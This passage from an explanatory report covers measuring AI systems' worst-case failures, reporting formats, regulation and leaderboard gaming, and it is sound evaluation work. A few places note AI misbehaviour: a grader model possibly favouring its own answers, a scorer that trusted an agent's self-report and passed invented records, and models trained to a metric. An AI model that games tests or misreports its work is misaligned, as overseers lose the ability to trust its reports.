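The evaluator also needs a rule for when graders disagree, because it affects how many severe failures are reported. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, and otherwise moved it down one level. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* used the more severe of two labels. If each of three graders independently recognizes a severe failure 90% of the time, requiring unanimity would record only 73% of severe failures as severe (0.9³), while taking the highest rating would catch 99.9%. But if each grader also mistakes a moderate failure for a severe one 5% of the time, taking the highest rating would inflate 14% of moderate failures. An assessor looking for the worst failures can start with the highest rating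 and have another expert review the disputed cases.

Finding an error and judging its severity are partly separate skills. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of machine translation, trained human experts found 65.3% of the major errors but found and correctly rated as major only 54.0%. A grader who notices every omitted allergy but marks some as minor would make the tool look safer than it is.

Language models are cheaper graders, but they differ in how strictly they use a scale. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, had five models rate the harm in 2,849 medical answers from 0 to 1. The strictest model's average rating was 0.158 and the most lenient's was 0.072. Correlations between pairs of graders were low, from 0.23 to 0.53. The most lenient grader had also written the answers, which may have biased its ratings in their favor. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa take the median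 of the five ratings, which limits the effect of one unusually strict or lenient model.

A median can't correct a mistake that most of the graders share. Owiredu-Ashley had models from three companies rate 188 runs and compared their ratings with those of a rule-based program. The models agreed closely with one another (an alpha of 0.91), and each matched the program on at least 86% of the runs. Yet all three rated every escalating chain as level 4 instead of level 6. Only a handful of runs were escalating chains, so these errors hardly affected the overall agreement. Caban recommends using graders from different model families, but these graders came from three families and still shared the mistake, so that precaution isn't enough by itself. An assessor should also give the graders some failures of known severity, especially from the top level, and report the results for that level separately.

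Another option is to have people judge severity. In Wu and colleagues' study, physicians had already rated each action, so the language model only had to match a system's advice to the rated actions. On that narrower task, the model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, with weighted kappas of 0.80 and 0.78.

### A safety score that is still an average

Rabanser and colleagues combine the frequency and severity of failures in one safety score:

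safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations)

A violation is a breach of a listed rule, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a cancellation the customer didn't request. Violations have a weight of 0.25 if their severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1.0 if high. If a run has several violations, only the worst counts. On the customer service benchmark τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and the newest models had the fewest violations overall.

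The researchers keep this score out of their overall reliability score because they regard safety violations as a "tail phenomenon". An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still get a high average, especially if it is also consistent and well calibrated. They treat safety as a separate hard constraint, so good results elsewhere can't make up for a decline in safety.

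But the safety score is itself an average. Suppose one agent commits a low-severity violation, such as putting files in the wrong folder, in 40% of its runs, and another commits a high-severity violation, such as deleting files, in 10%. The first scores 1 − 0.40 × 0.25 and the second scores 1 − 0.10 × 1.0, so both get 0.90.

Rabanser and colleagues also report the two parts of the score separately, which would distinguish these agents. It wouldn't distinguish the next two.

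| | Agent with only medium violations | Agent with low and high violations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a low violation | 0% | 8% |
| Runs with a medium violation | 12% | 0% |
| Runs with a high violation | 0% | 4% |
| Runs with any violation | 12% | 12% |
| Average severity of violations | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safety score | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The choice of weights is also a judgment. With these weights, one high-severity violation counts as much as four low-severity ones, but few companies would accept a deleted database to avoid four misplaced files. If the weight for low-severity violations were 0.05 instead of 0.25, the first agent in the earlier pair would score 0.98 and the second would still score 0.90.

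The boundaries between severity levels also affect a safety score. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, rate each error from 0 to 10. Their instructions describe 6 to 8 as high severity, with the exposure of personal data as an example, but the calculation treats ratings up to 8 as medium. An exposure rated 7 therefore counts half as much as a deletion rated 9. An assessor who receives a safety score should ask for the weights, the boundaries and the number of violations at each level.

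### Conditional value at risk

When losses have a natural unit such as dollars, an assessor can use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss within the worst stated fraction of cases. To estimate it from n runs, the evaluator sorts the runs by loss and averages the largest ones:

CVaR for the worst fraction α = sum of the α × n largest losses / (α × n)

Suppose a company can buy either of two payment systems. The first loses $10 in 10% of its runs, and the second loses $1,000 in 0.1% of its runs. Both lose an average of $1 per run.

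The worst 1% is 100 runs. For the small-loss system, all 100 lose $10, so the CVaR is $10. For the large-loss system, 10 of them lose $1,000 and the other 90 lose nothing, so the CVaR is $100.

| Runs included in the average | Small-loss system | Large-loss system |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | $1 | $1 |
| Worst 10% | $10 | $10 |
| Worst 1% | $10 | $100 |
| Worst 0.1% | $10 | $1,000 |

The fraction has to be small enough to reveal the difference. The supplier of the large-loss system could make it appear no riskier than its competitor's by reporting the CVaR for the worst 10%. The assessor should therefore choose the fraction before seeing any results.

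Value at risk, a related figure, can even reverse the ranking. At the 99% level, it is the smallest loss that at least 99% of runs don't exceed. That is $10 for the small-loss system but zero for the large-loss system, because 99.9% of the large-loss system's runs lose nothing. CVaR avoids this by averaging the losses beyond that point.

How much the difference matters depends on who bears the losses. If losses are independent, an insurer covering 100,000 runs a year should expect to pay about $100,000 for either system. The total would usually be within about $2,000 of that for the small-loss system and $20,000 for the large-loss system. A customer with only 200 runs would expect to lose $200 with either system, but would have an 18% chance of losing at least $1,000 with the large-loss system.

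CVaR is less suitable for the hospital because the hospital's severity levels only rank failures. A level 4 failure isn't twice as bad as a level 2 failure, so an average of levels has no clear meaning. If the hospital recorded only success or failure, CVaR would provide no information beyond the failure rate, because it would equal that rate divided by the chosen fraction, capped at 1.

### Two models with nearly the same mean

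Zhang and colleagues tested agents on collecting trade records and report three reliability figures besides the mean. Eight models each attempted five tasks ten times, with different random settings each time. The agents had to fetch the data page by page, and a score of 1 means the records were complete and correct.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 50 runs | 0.930 | 0.924 |
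| Lowest score | 0 | 0.787 |
| CVaR (mean of the worst fifth) | 0.720 | 0.799 |
| Share of runs scoring at least 0.9 | 72% | 60% |

CVaR here averages scores, not losses, so higher is better. Haiku's CVaR is 0.079 higher than GPT-5's, although their means differ by only 0.006. GPT-5 has a larger share of runs scoring at least 0.9, so which figure counts has to depend on what the buyer requires.

The lowest scores also showed where to look for a fault. GPT-4o had the fifth-highest mean, 0.805, but its lowest score was 0. On the task with duplicate records, it usually got either everything right or nothing. Zhang and colleagues ran that task 30 more times and found that the result depended on one mistake, requesting page 0, which is specific enough that a supplier could fix it. The model succeeded in all 14 runs in which it tried a different page number and failed in the other 16.

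None of these figures would have helped with the benchmark's original scoring program, which checked the format of a submission and the agent's own report of its work. It gave the correct records and a set of invented ones the same score, 0.987. Before relying on any worst-case figure, an assessor should submit deliberately wrong answers and check that they get low scores.

### When there are few severe failures

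CVaR, the average of the worst cases, uses only a small part of the data. The worst fifth of 50 runs is 10 runs, and at least one of GPT-5's worst ten scored 0. If only one did, the other nine averaged 0.80, almost the same as Haiku's worst ten, and that single run accounts for the entire difference in CVaR between the two models.

The problem is worse for rarer failures. If the company tests the large-loss system 1,000 times, the worst 1% is 10 runs, and each $1,000 loss among them adds $100 to the estimated CVaR. The true CVaR is $100, but the estimate depends heavily on how many of these losses happen to occur during the test.

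| $1,000 losses in 1,000 runs | Chance of this result | Estimated CVaR for the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | $0 |
| 1 | 37% | $100 |
| 2 | 18% | $200 |
| 3 or more | 8% | $300 or more |

More than a third of the time, the test would show no losses for the large-loss system. Critics can fairly argue that such a figure is too unstable for choosing between products.

One option is to report the number of failures at each severity level along with the number of runs, so that readers can see how much evidence there is. In Owiredu-Ashley's tests, for example, one defense reduced the share of successful attacks from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs at the two highest severity levels rose from one to three. He concludes that the remaining failures became more dangerous. Because he gives the counts, readers can see that a difference this small, with 50 runs in each condition, could easily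 be due to chance.

Another reply is to set a separate limit for the most serious class of failures and test it with an upper confidence bound, as for any rare failure. Suppose the hospital tests 3,000 summaries and finds at most one failure in each.

| Severity | Example | Limit | Failures found | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Misspelled ward name | 2% | 42 | 1.8% |
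| Moderate | Wrong date for a follow-up visit | 0.5% | 6 | 0.39% |
| Severe | Omitted drug allergy | 0.1% | 1 | 0.16% |

The tool meets the first two limits, but the test doesn't show that it meets the third. Its accuracy is 98.4%, and with the weights used by Rabanser and colleagues, its safety score would be 0.995. If the supplier corrected all 42 minor errors, the safety score would rise to 0.999, but the hospital would still lack the evidence it needs about allergies.

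## What the report should contain and what rules ask for

The supplier of the hospital's tool could truthfully report 98.4% accuracy in the test of 3,000 summaries without mentioning the omitted drug allergy. An assessor who wants more than average accuracy should tell suppliers, before testing starts, which figures to report.

### A one-page report

The table shows an example of such a report for the hospital's tool. The severity counts come from the 3,000-summary test, and the other results are invented for this example. Above the table, the supplier should give the product's version and settings, the date, and who ran the test.

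| Line | Question it answers | Entry for the hospital's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What limit is the evidence meant to support? | No more than 1 in 1,000 summaries of the hospital's own records omits a drug allergy, before staff review, at 95% confidence |
| Average with interval | How often does the tool succeed overall? | 2,951 of 3,000 correct, or 98.4% (95% interval 97.8–98.8%) |
| pass^k | Does the same request succeed every time? | pass^5 of 96%, from 200 records with ten runs each |
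| Lowest group | Who gets the worst results? | Children's ward, lowest of 12 wards: 141 of 150 correct, or 94% (89–97%) |
| Lowest score over stated variants | How far do results fall when conditions change? | 264 of 300 correct, or 88% (84–91%), when the records system returned incomplete data; lowest of 12 staff wordings and 2 faults |
| Failures by severity | How much harm could the failures do? | 42 minor, 6 moderate, 1 severe |
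| Upper confidence bound | How common could the named failure still be? | 0.16% for omitted allergies (1 in 3,000, one-sided, 95% confidence) |
| Conditions not tested | Where does the evidence stop? | Records in other languages; text planted to mislead the tool; later versions of the model |
| Access | Can somebody else check the figures? | Item-level results and transcripts open to the hospital and its auditor on a secure server |

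The bound of 0.16% is above the hospital's limit of 0.1%, so the test doesn't show that the tool meets the requirement. It doesn't show a breach either, since the observed rate of one omission in 3,000 is below that limit.

The hospital can use the other lines to decide where to look next. The supplier used a k of 5 because staff summarize the same record about five times during a patient's stay. If failures were spread evenly over the records, 98.4% accuracy would give a pass^5 of about 92%. The reported figure is higher, at 96%, which suggests that some records fail repeatedly. The hospital may be able to use the item-level results to work out which kind.

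The 88% result under that fault includes 36 failures, which the hospital should ask the supplier to grade by severity as well. If a third of them were omitted allergies, the fault would use up 40% of the permitted omissions even if it affected only 1 request in 100.

A supplier that hasn't measured something should keep the line for it and write "not tested". Otherwise a reader who doesn't know the format can't tell that anything is missing.

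Good results on every line of the one-page report would still not justify every use of a product. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of a hiring system that accurately predicts how long employees stay. An employer might take a low forecast as evidence that an applicant lacks diligence, but the system never measured diligence, and pay, working conditions and outside offers also affect how long people stay. The paper proposes a "Validity Case", in which an institution states its claim, gives the evidence for it, and says in advance what will happen if the evidence fails, such as a narrower permitted use. The report's requirement line should therefore name the decision that the output will support.

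### Voluntary guidance

The US guidance that comes closest to asking for such figures is AI 800-2, a draft that NIST published in January 2026. It covers automated benchmark tests and is mainly for technical staff, but NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, also invited comments from procurement specialists and other people who use evaluation reports. The draft classes measuring worst-case behavior as an emerging practice. In the line quoted earlier, it says only that high-stakes assessments "may" focus on best or worst cases.

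In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the Princeton researchers ask NIST to go further. They recommend what they call tail-risk reporting, in which evaluators give worst-case outcomes and the distribution of failure severity alongside the average. They also want evaluators to report how much results on each task varied between runs and how much scores changed with different wording or tools. They would add a warning that a single run doesn't establish that a system can do something reliably.

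The draft already encourages evaluators to release transcripts, also as an emerging practice. The researchers argue that nobody can properly assess an agent's safety without them. They found the wrong charges and refunds by checking transcripts against a list of rules, and accuracy scores would not have revealed these errors.

Comments on the draft closed on March 31, 2026. In early December, NIST's list of updates included newer drafts but no final version of AI 800-2. The office behind the draft, now called NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still works through voluntary standards and agreements. A buyer can cite the draft in a contract but can't assume that a supplier follows it.

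The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, its advice for outside evaluators, in July 2026. The network is made up of government bodies from ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. *Best Practice* recommends using mean accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. It describes summary statistics as "insufficient on their own" and tells evaluators to keep full logs, including those of any AI model that graded the answers. Evaluators can follow this advice without sharing the logs, so a buyer who wants to read them still has to ask.

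The network's document leaves out how to interpret results, along with tests of agents and deliberate attacks. An evaluator could follow it closely and give the hospital a sound figure of 88%, and the hospital would still have to decide whether 88% is acceptable. This division of work is reasonable, because the evaluator doesn't know how often the hospital's records system fails or what its staff would catch, but it means the buyer has to set the requirement.

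ISED, the government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, advises evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?* to disclose at least five things: the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflict of interest. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

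A supplier could make all five disclosures and still report only an average with its interval. The Canadian list is more useful for supporting disclosure of who the tester is and how they are related to the supplier, and for deciding who sees what. The public might get a summary, a government institute might get sensitive test material, and the developer would get the details of each weakness. ISED advises evaluators to withhold attack techniques and part of each test set from the public, since developers could train on published questions. Evaluators should still explain how they built and checked the withheld material.

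### What the EU AI Act requires

In the EU, suppliers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will be legally required to state each system's accuracy level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no numerical threshold.

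The European Commission's *Article 13* lists several other matters that the instructions must cover. In the table, "technical file" means the documentation a supplier prepares to show authorities that the system complies.

| Line of the one-page report | Closest duty in the Act |
|---|---|
| Average with interval | Declare the accuracy level and its metrics; no mention of an interval |
| pass^k | Perform consistently throughout the system's life; no measure specified |
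| Lowest group | Give performance for specific groups "when appropriate" in the instructions, and always in the technical file |
| Lowest score over stated variants | Declare the tested level of robustness, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it; no measure specified |
| Failures by severity | Describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights; no counts |
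| Upper confidence bound | None |
| Item-level results | Keep test logs and signed, dated test reports in the technical file |

On a plain reading, an average could satisfy the duty to declare accuracy but not the whole of Article 13. A supplier could cover much of the rest in words, though, without giving figures. For example, "Accuracy may be lower when records are incomplete" describes a known circumstance without revealing the 88%. The Act's preamble, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* page, urges suppliers to communicate performance clearly and without misleading statements. That would count against a supplier that knew about the 88% and gave only the 98.4%, although a preamble guides how a law is read and doesn't itself create duties.

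Authorities may see more than buyers do. The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires the technical file to give overall accuracy and accuracy for the specific groups on which the system is intended to be used, without the qualifier "when appropriate". The European Parliament and Council's *Annex IV* (2024), the original text of the same annex, also requires the supplier to keep test logs and signed reports. If the hospital's tool were a high-risk system, a regulator could therefore read the result for a patient group that the supplier had left out of the hospital's instructions. The hospital can ask for that part of the file in its contract.

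It is uncertain how authorities will apply these words. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in Article 15's provisions on robustness. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, treats the Act's breadth as a central difficulty in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), because the same few words must cover many techniques and uses. For example, a false match rate suits face recognition but would be meaningless for a summarizing tool.

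These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law dated July 8, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028, for AI inside products already covered by EU safety rules. The amending law has been in force since July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

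Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Suppliers that follow the EU's official standards are presumed to comply with the Act, so those standards could determine which figures they report. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Buyers who need worst-case figures before the remaining standards are published will have to specify the measures themselves.

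### How far published results fall short

Most published results lack the information needed to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked whether each score came with the settings another evaluator would need, including the temperature and maximum answer length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For agents, the test plan and the limits on the agent's run were missing every time.

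In 180 cases, a developer and an outside evaluator both reported results for the same model and benchmark. The outside evaluators disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers disclosed none.

Documentation for the median benchmark included only 3 of the 28 items the researchers looked for (10.7%). The true figure may be higher, because the researchers took descriptions from a database that covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Some of the missing information may exist in papers that the database didn't include.

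Few results have been checked independently, since only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be noise, because the threshold doesn't account for chance. The 181 cases are also too few and too unusual to show how often the scores reported by only one party would change if somebody repeated the tests. Still, an assessor with a single published score has no good reason to assume that another laboratory would get the same one.

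Reuel and colleagues didn't measure how many reports include a worst-case figure. Where reports do include one, missing test settings would make it hard to use. For example, a reader who doesn't know the temperature used in the test can't tell whether a pass^5 score applies to the product.

### Why suppliers publish averages

An average takes much less work to produce than the full page. For the hospital's tool, the page needs 3,000 summaries for the average and the bound, 2,000 for pass^5, and 4,200 for the 14 wordings and faults. If a person takes five minutes to grade each summary, grading all 9,200 takes about 770 hours, compared with about 42 hours for an average from 500 summaries. Automatic graders reduce this work, but somebody has to check them, and time is often short. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues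 (2025) note that developers usually write their reports on tight commercial schedules.

Averages are also easier to compare. A supplier can compare its average score on a well-known benchmark with those of dozens of other models. If it publishes its lowest score over 14 conditions, readers have nothing to compare that score with unless a rival used the same 14.

Lawyers may advise against publishing a weakness. If the supplier reports 88% accuracy with incomplete data and a patient later comes to harm in that situation, the report is evidence that the supplier knew. But concealment is also risky. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. A supplier that discloses a weakness can at least tell customers how to avoid it, for example by rejecting requests when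 the records system returns incomplete data.

A supplier that publishes its worst results may also lose sales to one that doesn't. Suppose a rival reports only that its tool is 98.5% accurate on the same mix of records. A buyer who sees the first supplier's figure of 94% for the children's ward, and no such figure from the rival, may choose the rival's tool even if it does worse on that ward.

Buyers can reverse this incentive by assuming that each missing result is the worst the average allows. The children's ward supplies 5% of the records, so the rival's accuracy there could be as low as 70% (1 − 0.015/0.05). Its pass^5 could be as low as 93% (0.985⁵).

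| | Supplier that reports every line | Rival that reports only the average |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Children's ward | 94% | Could be as low as 70% |
| pass^5 | 96% | Could be as low as 93% |

The rival may be better than these limits, but it has to publish its results to prove it. One small hospital that reads reports this way won't change a supplier's habits, but a large buyer might, and so might many small buyers using the same form.

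### The case for and against a mandatory common format

If the law required all suppliers to complete the same page, they would no longer gain an advantage by staying silent. The requirement would also help buyers too small to negotiate for data. McCaslin and colleagues argue that a common standard can save suppliers work by settling what they have to report. They cite the CONSORT guidelines in medicine, which set out what a clinical trial report should contain.

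Their own proposal, a checklist and three-page template for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, shows that a reporting format can include worst-case performance. It calls for statistics such as the mean and maximum score, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under alternative test conditions. For a dangerous capability, the maximum score is the worst case. The template also calls for a statement of what result would rule a danger in or out, which corresponds to the requirement line on the hospital's page.

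Opponents of a fixed format can cite Reuel and colleagues, who argue that earlier forms and checklists are very burdensome, duplicate work that suppliers have already done for other documents, and are not widely used. Reuel and colleagues' own format therefore accepts partly completed records, shows readers what is missing, and gives no grades. That approach is easier to adopt, but it lets suppliers omit their worst results.

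Gaming is a more serious risk. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches may encourage it or limit innovation. If every supplier had to report its lowest score over the same 12 wordings, developers could train their models on those 12. The reported score would rise while the tool kept failing on the wordings that nurses type. A full account of successful attacks would also help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give sensitive details to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

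Most of these objections apply to fixed measures and test questions rather than to a fixed set of lines. A law could require suppliers to complete all nine lines but let them write "not tested", so small suppliers could comply without paying for every test. It could leave the value of k, the groups and the variants to the buyer or to each industry's regulator. An independent evaluator could choose new wordings for each test, which would make them harder to train on.

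Many suppliers would probably write "not tested" on the difficult lines, but buyers would at least see the gap and could fill it with the limits calculated above. They would still struggle to compare suppliers that had chosen different groups or different values of k. For a single well-defined use, a regulator can solve that problem by also specifying the test, as NIST does when it runs every vendor's face recognition software on the same photographs.

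Large buyers can require worst-case reporting without waiting for a law. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement. A hospital group could include the nine lines in its next call for bids and reject any bid that leaves one blank.

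## Checking a supplier's figures and reaching a decision

In this invented example, a public agency wants an AI system to decide 20,000 payment cases a month. The agency defines a wrong payment as money sent to someone who isn't entitled to it, or in the wrong amount. It requires wrong payments to stay below 0.5% of cases overall and below 1% in every language group, both at 95% confidence.

The supplier offers "97% accuracy". At that rate the system would make 600 errors a month, but the agency can't tell how many would be wrong payments. If all of them were, the wrong-payment rate would be 3%, six times the limit. If none were, the system would refuse or delay 600 valid claims a month, so the agency needs a separate limit for those errors.

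### The agency's own test

The agency draws 1,200 recent cases at random, each from a different claimant. An experienced caseworker decides every case without seeing the system's answer. The system gets 1,164 right, which matches the advertised 97%. Of its 36 errors, 34 are refused or delayed claims and 2 are wrong payments.

point estimate = 2 / 1,200 = 0.17%

That is only a third of the limit. For the upper confidence bound, the agency uses the Clopper–Pearson equation for rare failures, with 2 failures in 1,200 tests:

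(1 − p)¹²⁰⁰ + 1,200 × p × (1 − p)¹¹⁹⁹ + 719,400 × p² × (1 − p)¹¹⁹⁸ = 0.05

p ≈ 0.52%

The point estimate comes to 33 wrong payments a month and the upper bound to 105, against a limit of 100. The test therefore falls just short of showing that the system meets the overall limit, and the results by language fall much further short.

| Language | Cases | Wrong payments | Point estimate | Upper bound at 95% |
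|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 600 | 1 | 0.17% | 0.79% |
| Spanish | 240 | 1 | 0.42% | 1.96% |
| Chinese | 210 | 0 | 0% | 1.42% |
| Vietnamese | 150 | 0 | 0% | 1.98% |

The bound for Vietnamese is 1 − 0.05^(1/150), or about 2%. Only English meets the 1% limit. The system made no wrong payments in Vietnamese or Chinese, but 150 and 210 cases are too few to show that it meets the limit in those languages.

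An evaluator who picks the lowest of many scores has to allow for chance error in the minimum. The agency doesn't need that correction because the system must pass in every language. If its true rate in Vietnamese is above 1%, it has less than a 5% chance of passing the Vietnamese test, and good results in other languages can't make up for a failure in Vietnamese.

### Four choices and their costs

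Suppose a caseworker costs $10 for each case they decide or check in full, and $2.50 for each quick review of the system's proposed decision. The supplier charges $2 a case.

Testing another 58 cases without a wrong payment would bring the overall bound down to 0.5%. Extending the test once in this way does little harm. But if the agency kept adding cases until the bound met the limit, and gave up only at the sixth wrong payment, a system with a true rate of exactly 0.5% would pass about 9% of the time rather than 5%. The agency should instead run a new test and fix its size and pass mark beforehand.

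A random sample of 2,100 cases with no more than five wrong payments would support the overall limit. About 1,050 would be in English, which is enough for that group, but only about 260 would be in Vietnamese. The agency adds cases in the three smaller groups until each has 773, and allows up to three wrong payments in each. The added cases count only toward their own language, because including them in the overall rate would distort it. The whole test takes about 3,370 cases and costs $33,700. A system that makes 1 wrong payment in 600 cases in every language would pass about three-quarters of the time.

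The agency could use the system for English cases only, but the first test doesn't support that either. The overall limit of 0.5% would then apply to the English cases alone, and their bound is 0.79%. Excluding the other cases also removes half the evidence. A new test of 2,100 English cases would cost $21,000.

**Human review.** A caseworker could look at each proposed decision before any money leaves. If reviewers catch a share c of the wrong payments,

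bound after review = bound before review × (1 − c)

For Vietnamese, reviewers would have to catch about half of the wrong payments. The agency can estimate c, the share they catch, by planting 50 wrong payments among the cases awaiting review. Because the failure rate and c are both uncertain, it calculates each at 97.5% confidence so that the combined result holds at 95%. This raises the Vietnamese bound before review to 2.43%. If reviewers catch 40 of the 50, c is at least 66.3%, and the bound after review is 2.43% × (1 − 0.663), or 0.82%. That meets the limit if reviewers do as well in Vietnamese as in other languages, and if the system's own errors are no harder to spot than the planted ones.

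**Refusal.** The agency can turn the system down and leave every case to its staff.

| Choice | Cost of further testing | Monthly cost | When the agency could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the system | None | $200,000 | Already in place |
| English only, no review | $21,000 | $120,000 | After passing a new test |
| All cases, with review | About $500 | $90,000 | Once reviewers have caught enough planted errors |
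| All cases, no review | $33,700 | $40,000 | After passing a new test |

At these prices, the agency should start with review and run the larger test on cases as they arrive. Review saves $110,000 a month compared with refusal. If the system passes the larger test, dropping the review saves another $50,000 a month, which covers the cost of the test in about three weeks. The result depends on reviews being quick, because at $8 a review the system would save nothing.

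If each wrong payment costs $400 to put right, correcting even 105 of them a month would cost $42,000, less than the $50,000 for review. This comparison supports skipping the review, but it leaves out the claimants who have to repay money they have already spent. It also assumes a steady error rate, and the rate could rise quickly once people learn which false claims the system accepts. If the agency decides that its limit is too strict, it can change it before inviting new bids, but relaxing it to fit a result the agency has already seen will lead suppliers to expect the same again.

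### How a worst-case figure can mislead

The supplier may respond with worst-case figures of its own. The agency can check them for seven common problems.

| Problem | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Groups chosen after the results | The groups differ from those in the requirement, and no dated plan lists them |
| Easy variants | Scores hardly fall on the supplier's variants but fall on the agency's |
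| A small k | k is lower than the number of times the same case comes back |
| The best of several submitted versions | The supplier won't give the number tested, and the score falls on new cases |
| A tested version that differs from the one sold | The delivered product gives different answers to cases in the test log |
| Grading errors | Deliberately wrong answers pass, or correct ones fail |
| A system trained to the metric | Scores are high on old test cases and lower on new ones of equal difficulty |

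Changing only how the cases are grouped could turn the agency's result into a pass. If the supplier merged Chinese and Vietnamese, the combined group would have 360 cases, no wrong payments and a bound of 0.83%. That is below the 1% limit, although neither language meets the limit separately.

A pass^k figure with a small k can hide almost as much. If the system reassesses each claim every month, the agency needs pass^12 to cover a year. At 97% accuracy, pass^12 could be as low as 69%, even though pass^2 would be at least 94%.

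### Selective submission and The Leaderboard Illusion

A supplier can improve its score without improving its product by testing many versions and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which rates models by having visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The paper counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. The companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they chose not to release.

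Chance tends to raise the highest of several ratings, just as it lowers the worst of many group scores. With β̂ₖ as the measured rating of version k, and N equally good versions,

average of max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N) > average of any single β̂ₖ

The agency's pass mark has the same weakness. If the supplier tested 27 versions, each exactly at the limit, on separate samples, there would be a 75% chance that at least one passed.

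Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. But a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise.

The size of the benefit is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of ratings arbitrarily. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and expects it to vanish as new votes arrive. The gain depends heavily on the margin of error. If 27 equally good versions each had a margin of 21 points, the highest rating would be about 21 points too high on average,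 and more votes would reduce both the margin and the overstatement. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the site, and they disclose this.

Arena has since adopted some of their recommendations. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 the site has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. It also publishes a list of retired models. But the researchers had also asked Arena to stop allowing scores to be withdrawn and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. The April 2026 policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several unreleased versions and withdraw them, and states no maximum. Companies can't stop testing of a public model once it has started.

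The tested version of a model can also differ from the released one, as happened with Llama 4. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the version it submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly downloadable version. It now requires written confirmation that the tested and released versions are identical for any model that visitors can try on the site before release. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

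The agency can put the same condition in its contract. It can also run 100 cases from the test log through the delivered product. If the answers differ from those in the log by more than the usual variation between runs, the supplier has changed something.

### Checking the grading

The agency should first grade a dummy system that does nothing. Caban cites a study in which do-nothing agents passed 38% of a benchmark's airline booking tasks. In the payment test, a dummy that refuses every claim would make no wrong payments, so it would fail only because of the separate limit on refused claims.

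The agency also needs to check the answers that passed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed 150 runs marked as failures and found a material rate of grading errors, but it reviewed no passes. For the agency, a wrong payment marked as correct is the more dangerous mistake, because it makes the upper bound too low.

Expert review of the test cases helps but misses some faults. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of the 1,699 coding problems from which OpenAI chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI later audited 138 of those 500, it still found tests that were too narrow or too wide. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined benchmarks of policy-based decisions, which are close to the agency's work. Some of the errors it traced affected both the reference answers and the procedure for checking them. If the agency used its payment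 software both to produce and to check the reference answers, a misread rule could go unnoticed. Caseworkers should therefore decide at least some of the cases from the written rules.

If the agency uses an AI grader, it should keep the same model and settings throughout. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) reports related benchmarks in which up to one verdict in six changed between identical runs. Switching to a grader from another model family shifted the scores but not the ranking. That shift might not matter to a buyer who only wants the better of two products, but the agency has a fixed limit, so a more lenient grader could turn a fail into a pass.

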